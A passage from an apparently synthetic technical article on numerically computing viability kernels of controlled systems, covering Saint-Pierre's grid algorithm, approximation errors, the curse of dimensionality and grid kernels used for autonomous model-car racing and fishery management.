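# Computing viability kernels numerically, and how the cost grows with dimension

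## What a viability kernel is and why dimension matters

The viability kernel of a controlled system is the set of all starting states from which some choice of controls keeps the system inside given limits. Engineers use viability kernels mostly to find out where a system, such as an aircraft, an underwater vehicle or a drug infusion during surgery, can operate safely. A computed kernel can also be the basis of a safety filter, a program that overrides the ordinary controller when the state nears the edge of the computed set. The main difficulty is that the most widely applicable methods need time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of variables in the state, and much of the research on viability kernels is about avoiding that growth.

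### Inside the limits, and able to stay there

Two numbers describe a car heading for a wall at any moment, its distance d from the wall and its speed v. These numbers form the state, and the number of them is the state dimension n, here 2. The control is the braking deceleration a, which in this example the driver can set anywhere from 0 to 8 metres per second squared. The dynamics, the rule by which the state changes, are d' = −v and v' = −a, where the prime means rate of change. The constraint set K is the set of states the system must never leave. The only limit here is that the car must not go through the wall, so K contains every state with d ≥ 0.

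Stopping from speed v under full braking takes v²/16 metres, so the kernel consists of the states with d ≥ v²/16. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car needs 25 metres to stop. If it is only 20 metres from the wall at that speed, its state is still in K because it has not broken any limit, but the state is outside the kernel because even under full braking the car will hit the wall 1.4 seconds later at about 9 metres per second.

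The gap between the two sets exists because the brakes are weak compared with the speed. Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems*, give this as the general reason for computing kernels at all: when control has bounds, some states inside the safe region lead out of it inevitably. For a system x' = f(x, u), with the control u restricted to a set U, they define the kernel as

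Viab(K) = { x₀ in K : some control u(·) keeps x(t) in K at every time t }.

A point is in the kernel if at least one path from it stays inside the region, even if other paths leave. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) illustrates this with two points inside the same region. Every path from the first point leaves in finite time, so that point is outside the kernel. From the second point, one path stays inside and another leaves, so it is in the kernel. Likewise, a driver 100 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second is in the kernel because braking can prevent a crash, even though never braking would cause one.

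A controlled invariant set is any set that some control can keep the state inside. The car states with v ≤ 10 and d ≥ v²/16 form one, since a driver who starts there can brake to a halt without leaving the set. The viability kernel is the largest controlled invariant set within K.

### An unstable system on a line

The car's kernel already has a curved edge. A simpler system makes a better test case, because its kernel is known exactly in any dimension. Its state is one number x, its dynamics are

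x' = x + cu, with u between −1 and 1,

and its constraint set is K = [−1, 1]. The constant c lies between 0 and 1. Left alone, the state drifts away from zero, faster the farther out it is, and the control can push back with a strength of at most c.

The kernel is the interval [−c, c]. If x₀ lies in [−c, c], the constant control u = −x₀/c is within bounds and makes x' = 0, so the state stays at x₀. If x₀ is greater than c, then x' ≥ x − c > 0 under any control, even the strongest push towards zero. So x − c is at least (x₀ − c)eᵗ, and the state reaches 1 no later than time ln((1 − c)/(x₀ − c)) and then exceeds it. The same argument with the signs reversed covers x₀ < −c.

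With c = 0.5, a trajectory starting at 0.6 leaves K within 1.6 time units. One starting at 0.51 can stay in K for up to 3.9 units before it also leaves. Trajectories that start just outside the kernel can therefore stay in K for a long time, so any method that tests safety by simulating over a limited time can mistake their starting states for safe ones.

The formula also gives the kernel for a finite horizon T, which is the set of states that some control can keep inside K until time T. Its edge is at c + (1 − c)e^(−T). For c = 0.5, that is 0.684 at T = 1, 0.525 at T = 3 and 0.503 at T = 5. The finite-horizon kernels contain the true kernel and shrink towards it as T grows. Many methods instead compute the complement, called the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states that leave K by time T whatever the control.

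Combining n independent copies of the system, each with its own control, gives an n-dimensional system. Its state is a list of n numbers, and K is the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ. Since no copy affects another, the whole state can stay in K exactly when every coordinate can stay in [−1, 1], so the kernel is the smaller cube [−c, c]ⁿ.

*An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hölderian Case* (Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1995) uses a slightly different form of this example to test a grid algorithm in two dimensions. In that system the two controls are limited jointly, because the pair (u, v) must lie in the unit ball. With Euclidean length, the kernel is a disc of radius c. The corner (c, c) of the square is outside it because holding the state there would take full force in both directions at once.

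### Where the idea came from

Aubin and colleagues trace viability theory to 1976 and to the title of biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. In the theory, "chance" means that the velocity x' may be any member of a set F(x) of available velocities, and "necessity" means that x(t) must stay in K. In the one-dimensional example, F(x) is the interval from x − c to x + c.

The original motivation for viability theory came more from economics and biology than from engineering. Optimal control, the established theory, chooses the path that minimises a cost function. Aubin (1982) objected in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* that this presupposes a decision maker, information about the future, and choices made once and for all at the start. An economy or an evolving species may have none of these. It must still meet a minimal requirement, which Aubin and Cellina (1982)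 describe in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory* as remaining "alive" within binding constraints.

The theory was preceded by a theorem of Nagumo, which Aubin and Cellina extend to systems with a choice of velocities. Roughly, and under some regularity conditions, a closed set is controlled invariant exactly when, at each of its points, at least one available velocity points into the set or along its edge. In the running example, the control u = −1 gives zero velocity at x = c, so [−c, c] passes this test. K fails it because the lowest available velocity at x = 1 is 1 − c, which is positive and points outward.

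In 1982 Aubin still thought it was too early to apply the theory in the engineering sense. The 2011 book's robotics chapter includes the safe envelope of a landing aircraft and routes for a small submarine, both computed with viability algorithms.

### Inner and outer approximations

Outside such simple examples, the kernel rarely has a formula, and a computer can usually only approximate it. An inner approximation is contained in the true kernel, so every point in it belongs to the kernel. An outer approximation contains the true kernel, so any point outside it can be ruled out.

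For c = 0.5, the interval [−0.45, 0.45] is an inner approximation and [−0.55, 0.55] is an outer one. The outer interval includes the state 0.53, which leaves K within 2.8 time units under any control. This is a false-safe state, meaning that a computed set includes it as safe although failure from it is unavoidable. The inner interval excludes some safe states, such as 0.47, but it contains no false-safe ones, which is why safety work generally uses inner approximations.

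A computed set can also be neither an inner nor an outer approximation. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that the usual grid algorithms for viability kernels have guarantees only in the limit of an infinitely fine grid. At any finite resolution, the result may include points outside the true kernel and miss points inside it.

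### The curse of dimensionality

The most direct way to compute a kernel is a grid method, which stores a value at every point of a grid over the state space. With 100 points along each axis, a system with 3 state variables needs a million points, which take up 8 megabytes at eight bytes per point. Six variables need 10¹² points (8 terabytes), and ten need 10²⁰ (800 million terabytes). Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by about 2ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables.

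This growth in computing resources with the state dimension, at a fixed accuracy, is called the curse of dimensionality. Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming, coined the phrase. Ellis (2024), in the university course notes *The Curse of Dimensionality*, traces it to the preface of a 1956 technical report.

Computing time can grow faster than storage, because an update may have to consider every pair of states, so the work grows with the square of the number of grid points. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example from a neighbouring field that uses the same kind of grid, John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine. The model has one state variable, mileage, on a grid of 175 points, and a computer can update every point in microseconds. With three engines and a joint replacement decision, the computation takes days. With five engines,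 the stored values alone need more than a terabyte, and a single update of all of them would take time on a geological scale.

The curse of dimensionality also affects the kernel's relative volume. In the n-dimensional running example, the kernel is a cube of side 2c inside K, a cube of side 2, so it fills a fraction cⁿ of K. The table uses c = 0.5.

| State dimension n | Grid points at 100 per axis | Share of K inside the kernel |
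|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 1/8 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 1/64 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | about one in a thousand |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | about one in a million |

Each coordinate has an even chance of being safe, so all twenty are safe together in about one in a million random draws. A method that learns from randomly chosen states in K would therefore train almost entirely on unsafe ones. A grid that stores only the safe points is still too large, because in ten dimensions the kernel contains 50¹⁰ of them, close to 10¹⁷.

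If the copies share one control budget, as in Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre's version, the kernel is a ball and fills an even smaller fraction of K. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats the ratio between a ball and the smallest cube around it as a "volume paradox". In ten dimensions, the ball fills about 0.25% of that cube, so with c = 0.5 the kernel's fraction of K falls from one part in a thousand to about 2.4 parts in a million.

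In high dimension, small errors at the edge also have a large effect on volume. Ellis calculates that the outer shell holding half the volume of the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ has thickness 1 − 2^(−1/n), which is about 0.21 in three dimensions and 0.034 in twenty. Scaled down to the kernel with c = 0.5, the twenty-dimensional shell is 0.017 thick, less than the spacing of a grid with 100 points per axis. Half of the kernel's volume therefore lies within one grid step of its edge. An inner approximation that stops at 0.48 instead of 0.5 keeps 96% of the kernel in one dimension but only 44% in twenty. In high dimension, an approximation can therefore have a low volume score even if its edge is nearly right everywhere.

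The grid-count form of the curse applies to any system on a full lattice, but the shrinking volume depends on how strong the control is. With c = 0.99 the kernel still fills 82% of K at n = 20, and with c ≥ 1 it is all of K in every dimension. The running example is also much easier than its grid count suggests, because its n copies are independent, so we can solve one on 100 points and reuse the answer for the rest. Real systems rarely split into independent parts like this, though many have some structure that a method can exploit.

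### Families of methods

The earliest methods used grids. Saint-Pierre's 1994 viability kernel algorithm starts with all the grid points in K and repeatedly deletes those from which no control leads to a remaining point. Level-set methods also use a grid, but they store the value of a function V at each point rather than a yes or no. This value function gives the smallest safety margin met under the best control, and it is positive where the state is safe. In 2013, Maidens and colleagues put the practical limit of both methods at 3 or 4 state variables.

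Another family of methods tracks a geometric shape, rather than a lattice of points, as the dynamics carry it backward in time. The shape may be a polytope (a body with flat faces), an ellipsoid, or the hull of a set of boundary points found by searching in chosen directions. Polytopes are the most accurate of these but become infeasible above four dimensions. Ellipsoids and boundary points can handle far more dimensions, but mostly for linear systems with convex constraints.

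Newer methods train a neural network to approximate the value function. A network has no lattice to store, so its size need not grow exponentially with n, but training alone does not show where the approximation is wrong, so it has to be checked separately. All of these approaches start from known equations of motion. When these equations are unknown, as with some robots and with language models, researchers first have to estimate the dynamics from data, and errors in that estimate carry over into the computed set.

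## An unstable system on a line: Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm

Saint-Pierre's algorithm computes a viability kernel by deleting each grid point from which no control leads to a remaining grid point. Patrick Saint-Pierre, a mathematician at Université Paris-Dauphine, published the convergence proof in 1994. The running example x' = x + cu on K = [−1, 1] is a good test because we know its kernel is [−c, c] and can therefore measure the algorithm's errors.

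### Deleting states with no successor

Suppose first that the system really does move in steps, and write G(x) for the set of states that it can reach from x in one step, the successors of x. The algorithm starts from K₀ = K and applies the same rule over and over:

Kₖ₊₁ = { x in Kₖ : at least one successor of x lies in Kₖ }.

The first pass deletes the states from which every control leads out of K in one step. The second deletes the states whose successors all lie outside K or were deleted in the first pass. After k passes, the remaining states are exactly those from which some choice of controls keeps the system in K for k steps. No pass restores a deleted state, so the set of remaining states never grows.

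The states that survive every pass form the kernel of the stepped system. No pass removes a kernel state, because all kernel states start in K₀, and as long as they are all present, each has a successor among them and so survives the next pass. Conversely, suppose a state x survives every pass. Then at each pass, x has at least one successor in the current set. The sets of these successors are nonempty, and each lies inside the one before, so if K is closed and bounded and G is reasonably well behaved, they have a point in common. That point is a successor of x that also survives every pass, so the system can step from x to it, and onward in the same way, without leaving K.

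On a finite grid the process must stop, because each pass either deletes at least one point or changes nothing, and once a pass changes nothing, no later pass will either. A grid of N points therefore needs at most N passes that delete points, and usually far fewer. A user who runs out of time can stop earlier, and the remaining set is an outer approximation of the stepped system's kernel, because only states outside the kernel have been deleted.

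### The time step

Real systems move continuously, so the algorithm needs a discrete-time approximation. The simplest is Euler's method, which holds the velocity constant during each time step ρ. From x, the system moves to some point of x + ρF(x), where F(x) is the set of velocities available at x. Euler's method can give badly wrong results when used alone.

A point rotates about the centre of a disc of radius 1, with x' = −y and y' = x and no control. Every trajectory is a circle, so no state ever leaves the disc and the kernel is the whole disc. An Euler step of size ρ follows the tangent, so it moves the point (1, 0) to (1, ρ), at distance √(1 + ρ²) from the centre. Every further step multiplies the distance by the same factor. Under repeated steps, every state except the centre therefore eventually leaves the disc, and the algorithm deletes it, however small ρ is.

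The remedy is to thicken the set of successors by the largest error Euler's method can make in one step. Let M be the greatest speed anywhere in K, and let l be the Lipschitz constant of F, meaning that the sets of velocities at two states differ by at most l times the distance between the states. At time s into the step, the state has moved at most Ms, so its set of velocities has shifted by at most lMs. Integrating this bound from s = 0 to s = ρ gives a position error of at most Mlρ²/2. The thickened successor set contains every state within that distance of x + ρF(x).

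For the rotating point, M and l are both 1, so the thickening is ρ²/2. An Euler step from the rim lands outside the disc by √(1 + ρ²) − 1, which is just under ρ²/2, so the thickening is barely enough to bring the point back, and the whole disc survives.

### The grid

Replacing K by a grid creates another difficulty, because the successors of a grid point form a small patch of the state space that may fall between grid points. The algorithm would then delete the point even if it is safe. Let α be the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, which on a line is half the grid spacing. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre thicken the successor set by a further α so that every patch reaches at least one grid point.

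Guaranteeing that no safe state is lost requires a larger thickening, because a step from a safe state must reach a surviving grid point, not just any grid point. *Randomized Algorithm* (Djeridane, Cruck and Lygeros, 2008) uses a thickening of (2 + lρ)α in its survival test. A safe state may lie up to α from the grid point that stands for it, one step can stretch that gap to (1 + lρ)α, and rounding the end of the step to the grid adds another α. With this thickening, every state in the true kernel lies within α of a surviving grid point, provided that the initial grid also includes points up to α outside K. The survivors and the cells around them then form an outer approximation.

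### A coarse run

In the running example with c = 0.5, the fastest velocity in K is 1 + c, so M = 1.5, and l = 1. With the two basic thickenings, the lowest successor of a state x is

(1 + ρ)x − ρc − Mlρ²/2 − α.

A positive state can stay where it is, or move inward, if this number is no greater than x. Setting the two equal and dividing by ρ gives the half-width of the surviving set:

w = c + Mlρ/2 + α/ρ.

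With ρ = 0.2 and a grid spacing of 0.1, α = 0.05, the grid has 21 points, and the formula gives 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.9. The lowest successor of x is 1.2x − 0.18. For x = 1 this is 1.02, which is outside K, so the first pass deletes 1 and, by symmetry, −1. For x = 0.9 it is 0.9, which is a surviving grid point. The second pass deletes nothing, and the algorithm stops with 19 points. Since 0.9 survives by exact equality, a floating-point error in the last digit could delete it and leave 0.8 as the edge.

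The true kernel extends only to 0.5, so the result is a poor outer approximation. With the stricter thickening of (2 + lρ)α, the half-width is 1.2, which is beyond the edge of K, so the algorithm deletes nothing.

Shortening the time step without refining the grid makes the result worse. With ρ = 0.1 on the same grid, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.075 + 0.5 = 1.075, and again every point survives. The state moves less in a shorter step, and once that movement is small compared with the grid spacing, the algorithm cannot distinguish a state drifting outward from one standing still. The term α/ρ measures this effect and is why the spacing must shrink faster than ρ.

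### What accuracy costs

Suppose we want the computed edge to be within 0.05 of the true one. The coarsest grid that achieves this has the largest α. Setting the error, 0.75ρ + α/ρ, equal to 0.05 gives α = ρ(0.05 − 0.75ρ), which is greatest at ρ = 1/30, or about 0.033. Then α is 1/1200 and the spacing is 1/600, so the grid needs about 1,200 points across K. The time step and the grid each contribute half of the error.

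For a target error e, the same calculation gives 2Ml/e² points per axis, or 3/e² here. The table applies this to n independent copies of the system. If we measure distances coordinate by coordinate, the copies do not affect one another, so each axis has the same error as in the one-dimensional run.

| Error at the edge | Time step ρ | Points per axis | In the plane | In three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
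| 0.1 | 0.067 | 300 | 90,000 | 27 million |
| 0.05 | 0.033 | 1,200 | 1.4 million | 1.7 billion |
| 0.025 | 0.017 | 4,800 | 23 million | 111 billion |
| 0.01 | 0.0067 | 30,000 | 900 million | 27 trillion |

The error falls only with the square root of the spacing, so halving it requires four times as many points on each axis. In n dimensions, this multiplies the total number of points by 4ⁿ, compared with 2ⁿ for halving the spacing. With 100 points per axis, the computed edge is at 0.67 at best.

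The algorithm stores only a yes or no for each point, and one bit per point is about as little as any grid method can use. At an error of 0.05, the three-dimensional grid takes 216 megabytes, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. A six-dimensional grid would take 3 × 10¹⁸ bits, or roughly 370,000 terabytes. The stricter thickening, which provides the guarantee, needs about 2,400 points per axis for the same accuracy, twice as many as before, so the three-dimensional grid becomes about eight times larger.

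The one-dimensional run at ρ = 1/30 also shows how much accuracy is lost by stopping early. The edge starts at 1 and moves inward by nine grid points in the first pass, but by only one point per pass near the end. It takes 86 passes to reach 0.55, and one more to confirm that nothing changes. After 40 passes, the edge is at 0.652. Forty steps of 1/30 cover 1.33 time units, and the exact kernel for that horizon ends at 0.632, so the set computed by then is a fair outer approximation of the finite-horizon kernel.

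### The convergence theorems

The worked example suggests that the computed set approaches the true kernel as ρ and α/ρ both go to zero. The theorems establish convergence for a wide class of systems but don't give its rate.

In *Approximation of the viability kernel*, Saint-Pierre (1994) shows that, with a suitable discretisation, the kernels of the stepped systems converge to the true kernel as the time step ρ goes to zero. K must be closed and bounded, and F must be a Lipschitz Marchaud map. This means that the velocities available at each state form a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set, that a small change in the state changes this set only slightly, and that speeds grow at most in proportion to the distance from the origin. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre show that thickening by Mlρ²/2 gives a suitable discretisation. For plain Euler steps, the limit is guaranteed only to lie inside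 the true kernel, and the rotating disc shows how small a part of the kernel it can be.

The convexity condition fails when a control has only two settings, say full left and full right, because a set of two distinct velocities is not convex. A real system can closely approximate any velocity in between by switching rapidly between the settings. The theorems apply once the model includes those intermediate velocities.

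Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre then extend the result by weakening the Lipschitz condition to a Hölder condition and replacing the continuous state space with a grid. Under the Hölder condition, the velocities at two states a distance d apart may differ by up to l·d^β, where β may be less than 1. For example, a velocity that behaves like √|x| near zero satisfies the condition with β = 1/2 but is not Lipschitz. The full algorithm in their theorem thickens the successors by lρ^(1+β) for the time step and by the same amount again for the grid. It also enlarges K slightly before placing the grid points. The theorem requires α to be at most lρ^(1+β) and α^β to be at most ρ^(1+β).

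In the Lipschitz case, with β = 1, these conditions mean that α can be at most ρ² or lρ², so the spacing must shrink like the square of the time step. This is stricter than the error formula, which only requires α to shrink faster than ρ, but it is no drawback, because the grid with the fewest points in the worked run had α = Mlρ²/2, which follows the same square law. In the running example, the thickenings in the theorem give a half-width of c + 2ρ. An error of 0.05 then requires ρ = 0.025 and 1,600 points per axis, a third more than the best choice.

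### The disc in the plane

Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre tested the algorithm numerically on the planar example with a shared control budget, whose kernel is a disc. They used the square [−1, 1]² with grid spacings of 1/2ᵏ and show the result for k = 8, where the grid has 513 points per side and 263,169 in all. They print a picture but no error figures.

The formula for the half-width carries over to the radius of the disc, with two changes. The greatest speed now occurs at the corners of the square, so M = √2 + c, and the farthest a state can be from a grid point is half the diagonal of a cell. For c = 0.5 and a spacing of 1/256, the smallest error possible with the basic thickenings is about 0.10, at a time step ρ near 0.054. A grid of more than a quarter of a million points would therefore give a disc of radius about 0.6, with 1.4 times the area of the true kernel. Such a disc can look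 convincing because it is round and in the right place, but it includes a wide ring of false-safe states.

### Why the error differs between systems

Thickening by a distance r in every time step of length ρ is equivalent to giving the control an extra speed r/ρ in any direction. In the running example, the algorithm therefore computes the exact kernel of a system whose control has strength c + Mlρ/2 + α/ρ instead of c. The error depends on how much the kernel grows when the control becomes slightly stronger, and here the kernel grows in direct proportion to the control's strength.

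Some systems need a much finer grid for the same accuracy. One example is x' = x² on [−1, 1] with no control. Negative states drift up towards zero and positive states leave the interval, so the kernel is [−1, 0]. Because the drift is extremely slow near zero, a small extra speed can cancel it over a wide range. Here M = 1 and l = 2, and the computed edge lies at √(ρ + α/ρ) instead of 0. An error of 0.05 requires ρ = 0.00125 and 640,000 points on a single axis, over 500 times as many as the running example needs.

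The algorithm fails in another way on the system x' = 1.1 − x. Every trajectory heads for 1.1, which is just outside K, so the kernel is empty. But an extra speed of 0.1 would hold the state at 1 and make all of K safe. With M = 2.1 and l = 1, the algorithm adds at least that much on any grid of fewer than about 420 points, whatever the time step, so it returns the whole of K. On a slightly finer grid, with a well-chosen time step, it correctly returns the empty set.

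Research on the speed of convergence supports this. Rieger, in *Shadowing and the Viability Kernel Algorithm*, proves that the algorithm converges linearly for a certain class of systems with a shadowing property, which means roughly that every approximate trajectory has a true one close to it. Böhm (2016), in *The viability kernel algorithm*, studies a related question, how the kernel responds when the limits themselves are shifted slightly outward. He gives several examples in which the kernel does not change in proportion to the shift, and finds that the conditions that guarantee proportionality are rather restrictive. Djeridane and colleagues quote a more optimistic bound, under which the time step alone can never extend the computed set more than Mρ beyond the true kernel. With their thickening, which is twice Mlρ²/2, the error in the running example exactly equals that bound. The system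 x' = x² violates the bound, since at ρ = 0.01 the bound is 0.01 and the actual error is 0.14.

A user who does not know the kernel therefore cannot infer the error from the grid spacing. Running the algorithm at several resolutions helps, because a set that is still shrinking noticeably as the grid is refined has not converged. This check can miss errors, however. For the system x' = 1.1 − x, the computed set is the same on every coarse grid and then changes completely once the grid is fine enough.

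### Random points instead of a lattice

The amount of computation the algorithm needs depends on α. Each grid point can represent the states within α of it, which form a cube of side 2α if we measure distance coordinate by coordinate. Covering [−1, 1]ⁿ takes at least (1/α)ⁿ such cubes, so no arrangement of the points can avoid exponential growth in n while keeping the same α.

Djeridane and colleagues dropped the uniform α and ran the deletion procedure on points drawn at random from K, in examples with two to five state variables. For an error of about 5%, they report using 22,000 points in two dimensions, 65,000 in three, 120,000 in four and 350,000 in five. A level-set grid of comparable accuracy had about 2.5 million points in five dimensions. They describe the growth as polynomial, but four counts are hardly enough to establish that. The number of points rises by an average factor of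 about 2.5 with each added variable, which would fit slow exponential growth just as well.

The saving also has a drawback, which they acknowledge. Random points leave gaps, and the algorithm discards a safe state if its only successors fall into a gap. The result is therefore no longer guaranteed to be an outer approximation, and there is a nonzero probability that it is a bad one.

### Leaving out the thickening

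Without the thickening, which makes coarse results so pessimistic about accuracy, the program would be simpler. It would take a plain Euler step for each control, round the endpoint to the nearest grid point, and check whether that point is still in the set. The rounding acts like a thickening of α for the grid, but nothing covers the error of the time step.

One example is a system with two independent coordinates, x' = x + 0.5u as before and y' = −11y, both limited to [−1, 1]. Since y decays rapidly to zero, every value of y is safe, and the true kernel is the rectangle with |x| ≤ 0.5 and |y| ≤ 1. The settings are again the coarse ones, ρ = 0.2 and a spacing of 0.1.

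In the x direction, the best control moves the state 0.7 to 0.74, which rounds back to 0.7, so the program keeps it. The real system, however, leaves K from 0.7 within 0.92 time units under any control. In the y direction, an Euler step multiplies y by −1.2 because the step is too long for such fast decay. The state 0.3 goes to −0.36, which rounds to −0.4, then to 0.5, −0.6, 0.7, −0.8 and 1.0, and then leaves K. The program therefore deletes 0.3, and only values of y between −0.2 and 0.2 survive.

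The computed set is the rectangle with |x| ≤ 0.7 and |y| ≤ 0.2. It contains the false-safe state (0.7, 0) and omits the safe state (0, 0.5), so it is neither an inner nor an outer approximation. Thickening for the time step would restore the outer property, but M and l are both 11 for this system, so the thickening would be 2.42. That is wider than K, so the algorithm would never remove a point. A useful outer approximation requires a much shorter time step, and with it a much finer grid.

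Published descriptions of the algorithm differ on this point. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes it as approaching the kernel from outside, wrongly including a smaller share of points as the grid becomes finer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* warns that it can both wrongly include points and wrongly exclude them, and offers a method whose bounds hold at every resolution. Both descriptions can be right, since the errors depend on how much thickening the program applies.

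Even the fully thickened algorithm can prove that a state is unsafe but never that one is safe, because it treats every rounding error as helping the control. For safety work, this is the worse direction in which to err. Treating the errors as working against the control gives a set that errs the other way. In *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017), Liniger and Lygeros treat the grid error as a disturbance that the control has to withstand, so that if a grid point is safe, so is the whole cell around it.

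## Model racing cars and a fishery: grid kernels in use

In *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, Alexander Liniger and John Lygeros of ETH Zurich used a grid kernel to race 10-centimetre-long remote-controlled cars around a track 37 centimetres wide. Their program computes the kernel in advance and looks it up many times a second while a car drives.

### From six variables to four

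The full car model has six state variables: two for position, one for heading, and three for velocity (forward, sideways and turning). With only 50 values for each velocity variable, a grid would have 125,000 velocity combinations at every position and heading.

The planner avoids this by considering only drives made of 0.16-second segments at constant velocity. It picks each segment from 129 modes, which are combinations of speed and steering angle at which the forces on the car balance. The state is then the position, heading and current mode, and the control is the choice of the next mode. A list of permitted transitions rules out velocity changes too abrupt for the real car.

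The coarser of two grids has points 4 centimetres apart in position and 0.04 radians apart in heading. That gives about 508,000 combinations of position and heading, so with 129 modes the grid has 65.5 million points. A finer grid, with a spacing of 3 centimetres, has 157.3 million. With 125,000 velocity combinations instead of 129 modes, the coarser grid would have had more than 60 billion points, nearly a thousand times as many as it has with the modes. But the kernel computed with modes describes a car whose velocity jumps between segments, which is impossible for a real car.

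### What the kernel does inside the planner

The planner lists possible sequences of three segments and picks the one that takes the car farthest along the track. A second controller, which uses the full six-variable model, then steers the car along that path. Without a kernel, the planner discards only sequences that leave the track, so it can pick one that ends just before a bend with the car going too fast to stay on the track. With the kernel, every segment must end in a kernel state, so the planner can always find another segment, as long as the car moves as the model predicts.

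The kernel also speeds up planning, because the planner can skip every continuation of a segment that ends outside it. In simulation, the median planning time fell from 43.7 milliseconds to 0.9, and the longest fell from 334 to 8. The controller has to act every 20 milliseconds, so only the version with the kernel is fast enough. The mean lap time fell from 8.77 seconds to 8.57 with the coarse kernel. Adding a fourth segment raised the median planning time to 17 milliseconds and saved only a hundredth of a second per lap.

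This shifted computation from during the race to before it. The table gives the computing times on a quad-core desktop machine for the ordinary algorithm and for a version that treats the grid's rounding error as a worst-case disturbance.

| Kernel | Grid points | Time to compute | Mean lap in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, coarse grid | 65.5 million | 5 hours | 8.57 s |
| Ordinary, fine grid | 157.3 million | 12 hours | 8.39 s |
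| With opponent, coarse grid | 65.5 million | 44 hours | 8.60 s |
| With opponent, fine grid | 157.3 million | 110 hours | 8.41 s |

The kernels take one byte per point, so the larger one needs only 157 megabytes. The planner also stores which controls are safe at each point, and that table is 27 times as large, 4.2 gigabytes on the fine grid.

### Rounding error as an opponent

The ordinary algorithm tests only grid points, but a car's state is almost never exactly at one. Let r be half the grid spacing, so the cell around a grid point contains the states within r of it in every coordinate. Let f(x, u) be the state one step after x under control u, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. If the car's true state is anywhere in the cell of x, its next state under u differs from f(x, u) by at most Lr in each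 coordinate.

Liniger and Lygeros add this difference to the model as a disturbance v, which an imaginary opponent selects:

next state = f(x, u) + v, with v between −Lr and Lr in each coordinate.

A grid point now survives a pass only if, for every v, some control brings the next state into the cell of a surviving point. The control may depend on v because v represents the car's position within its cell, which the controller can measure. The points that survive every pass form a discriminating kernel, the largest set in which the control can keep the state whatever the opponent does.

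The offset of any state in a surviving cell from the grid point corresponds to one v. The test covered that v, so some control takes the state into a surviving cell, where the same argument applies. The surviving cells together therefore form a controlled invariant set. If they all lie entirely within K, they are an inner approximation of the planning model's kernel.

A computer can't try every v, and checking only a finite sample could miss a value between samples that lets the opponent win. So for each sampled v and each control, the algorithm computes the whole box of disturbances that lead to the same grid point. It keeps a point only if the boxes for the successful controls together cover the full range of v.

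In the running example with c = 0.5 and a grid spacing of 0.1, r is 0.05. An exact time step of length ρ stretches distances by L = e^ρ, and the strongest inward control takes x to Lx − 0.5(L − 1). The worst disturbance adds 0.05L. From the grid point 0.5, the state reaches 0.5 + 0.05L, which is past its cell's edge at 0.55, so the algorithm deletes the point. From 0.4, the state reaches 0.5 − 0.05L, which is less than 0.45, so the point survives. For any time step, the surviving cells fill [−0.45, 0.45], which is an inner approximation. On the same grid, Saint-Pierre's thickened algorithm gave an edge at 0.9.

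In this example, the edge of the computed set is less than one grid step inside the kernel's true edge. But with n independent copies, the computed set fills only 0.9ⁿ of the kernel, which is 66% for n = 4 and 35% for n = 10.

The loss for the racing cars is larger. The ordinary algorithm keeps about 35% of the grid points in K at every resolution, while the version with the opponent keeps far fewer on a coarse grid and approaches 35% only as the grid becomes fine. One reason is that a single L applies to every coordinate. For a car driving straight at 2 metres per second, a heading error of 0.02 radians moves the end of a segment sideways by 6.4 millimetres, so L is about 1.32. The opponent can then also change the heading by 0.026 radians at every step, although the heading error of a real segment stays at 0.02. Computing L separately for each mode, as Liniger and Lygeros do, reduces the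 loss but doesn't remove it.

With obstacles at awkward points on the track, the version of the kernel with the opponent was empty, while the ordinary kernel guided a simulated car past the same obstacles. The modelled car cannot stop and wait, because even its slowest mode moves at 0.6 metres per second. An empty set is still a valid inner approximation, but it is useless for driving.

### On the real track

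In 200 seconds of driving with real cars, the median lap was 8.86 seconds with the ordinary coarse kernel and 8.94 with the opponent version. A car came within half a centimetre of the track's edge, which counted as violating the limits, at 42 time steps with the ordinary kernel and 46 with the opponent version.

Liniger and Lygeros describe the second driving style as safer, and the cars did brake earlier before bends, but these counts don't show fewer violations. The guarantee covers rounding error in the planning model, while most violations came from differences between the model and the real car. To allow for those differences, Liniger and Lygeros had already computed the kernels for a track narrowed by 1.5 centimetres at each edge. If a car's state still fell outside the kernel, the planner treated it as being in a neighbouring safe cell, or stopped the car if there was none.

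An opponent can also represent uncertainty about the surroundings. Liniger and van Gool (2020) model the road ahead as the opponent in *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving using an Adversarial Road Model*, and require each plan to end in the resulting safe set.

### A classifier in place of the table

The racing planner can try every permitted next mode at each point because the list is short. Some ecological models have far too many combinations of controls for that. In *Defining yield policies in a viability approach* (2008), Chapel, Deffuant, Martin and Mullon looked for fishing policies that keep the Southern Benguela marine ecosystem within set limits. Their model covers detritus, phytoplankton, zooplankton and two groups of fish. Maidens and colleagues count 6 state variables and 51 controls in it. With just two settings per control, there would be 2⁵¹, or about two quadrillion,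 combinations to try at every grid point.

The method replaces the table of safe points with a support vector machine, a classifier that describes the boundary between two classes by a formula. Chapel and Deffuant (2006), in *SVM Viability Controller Active Learning*, give it as

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b.

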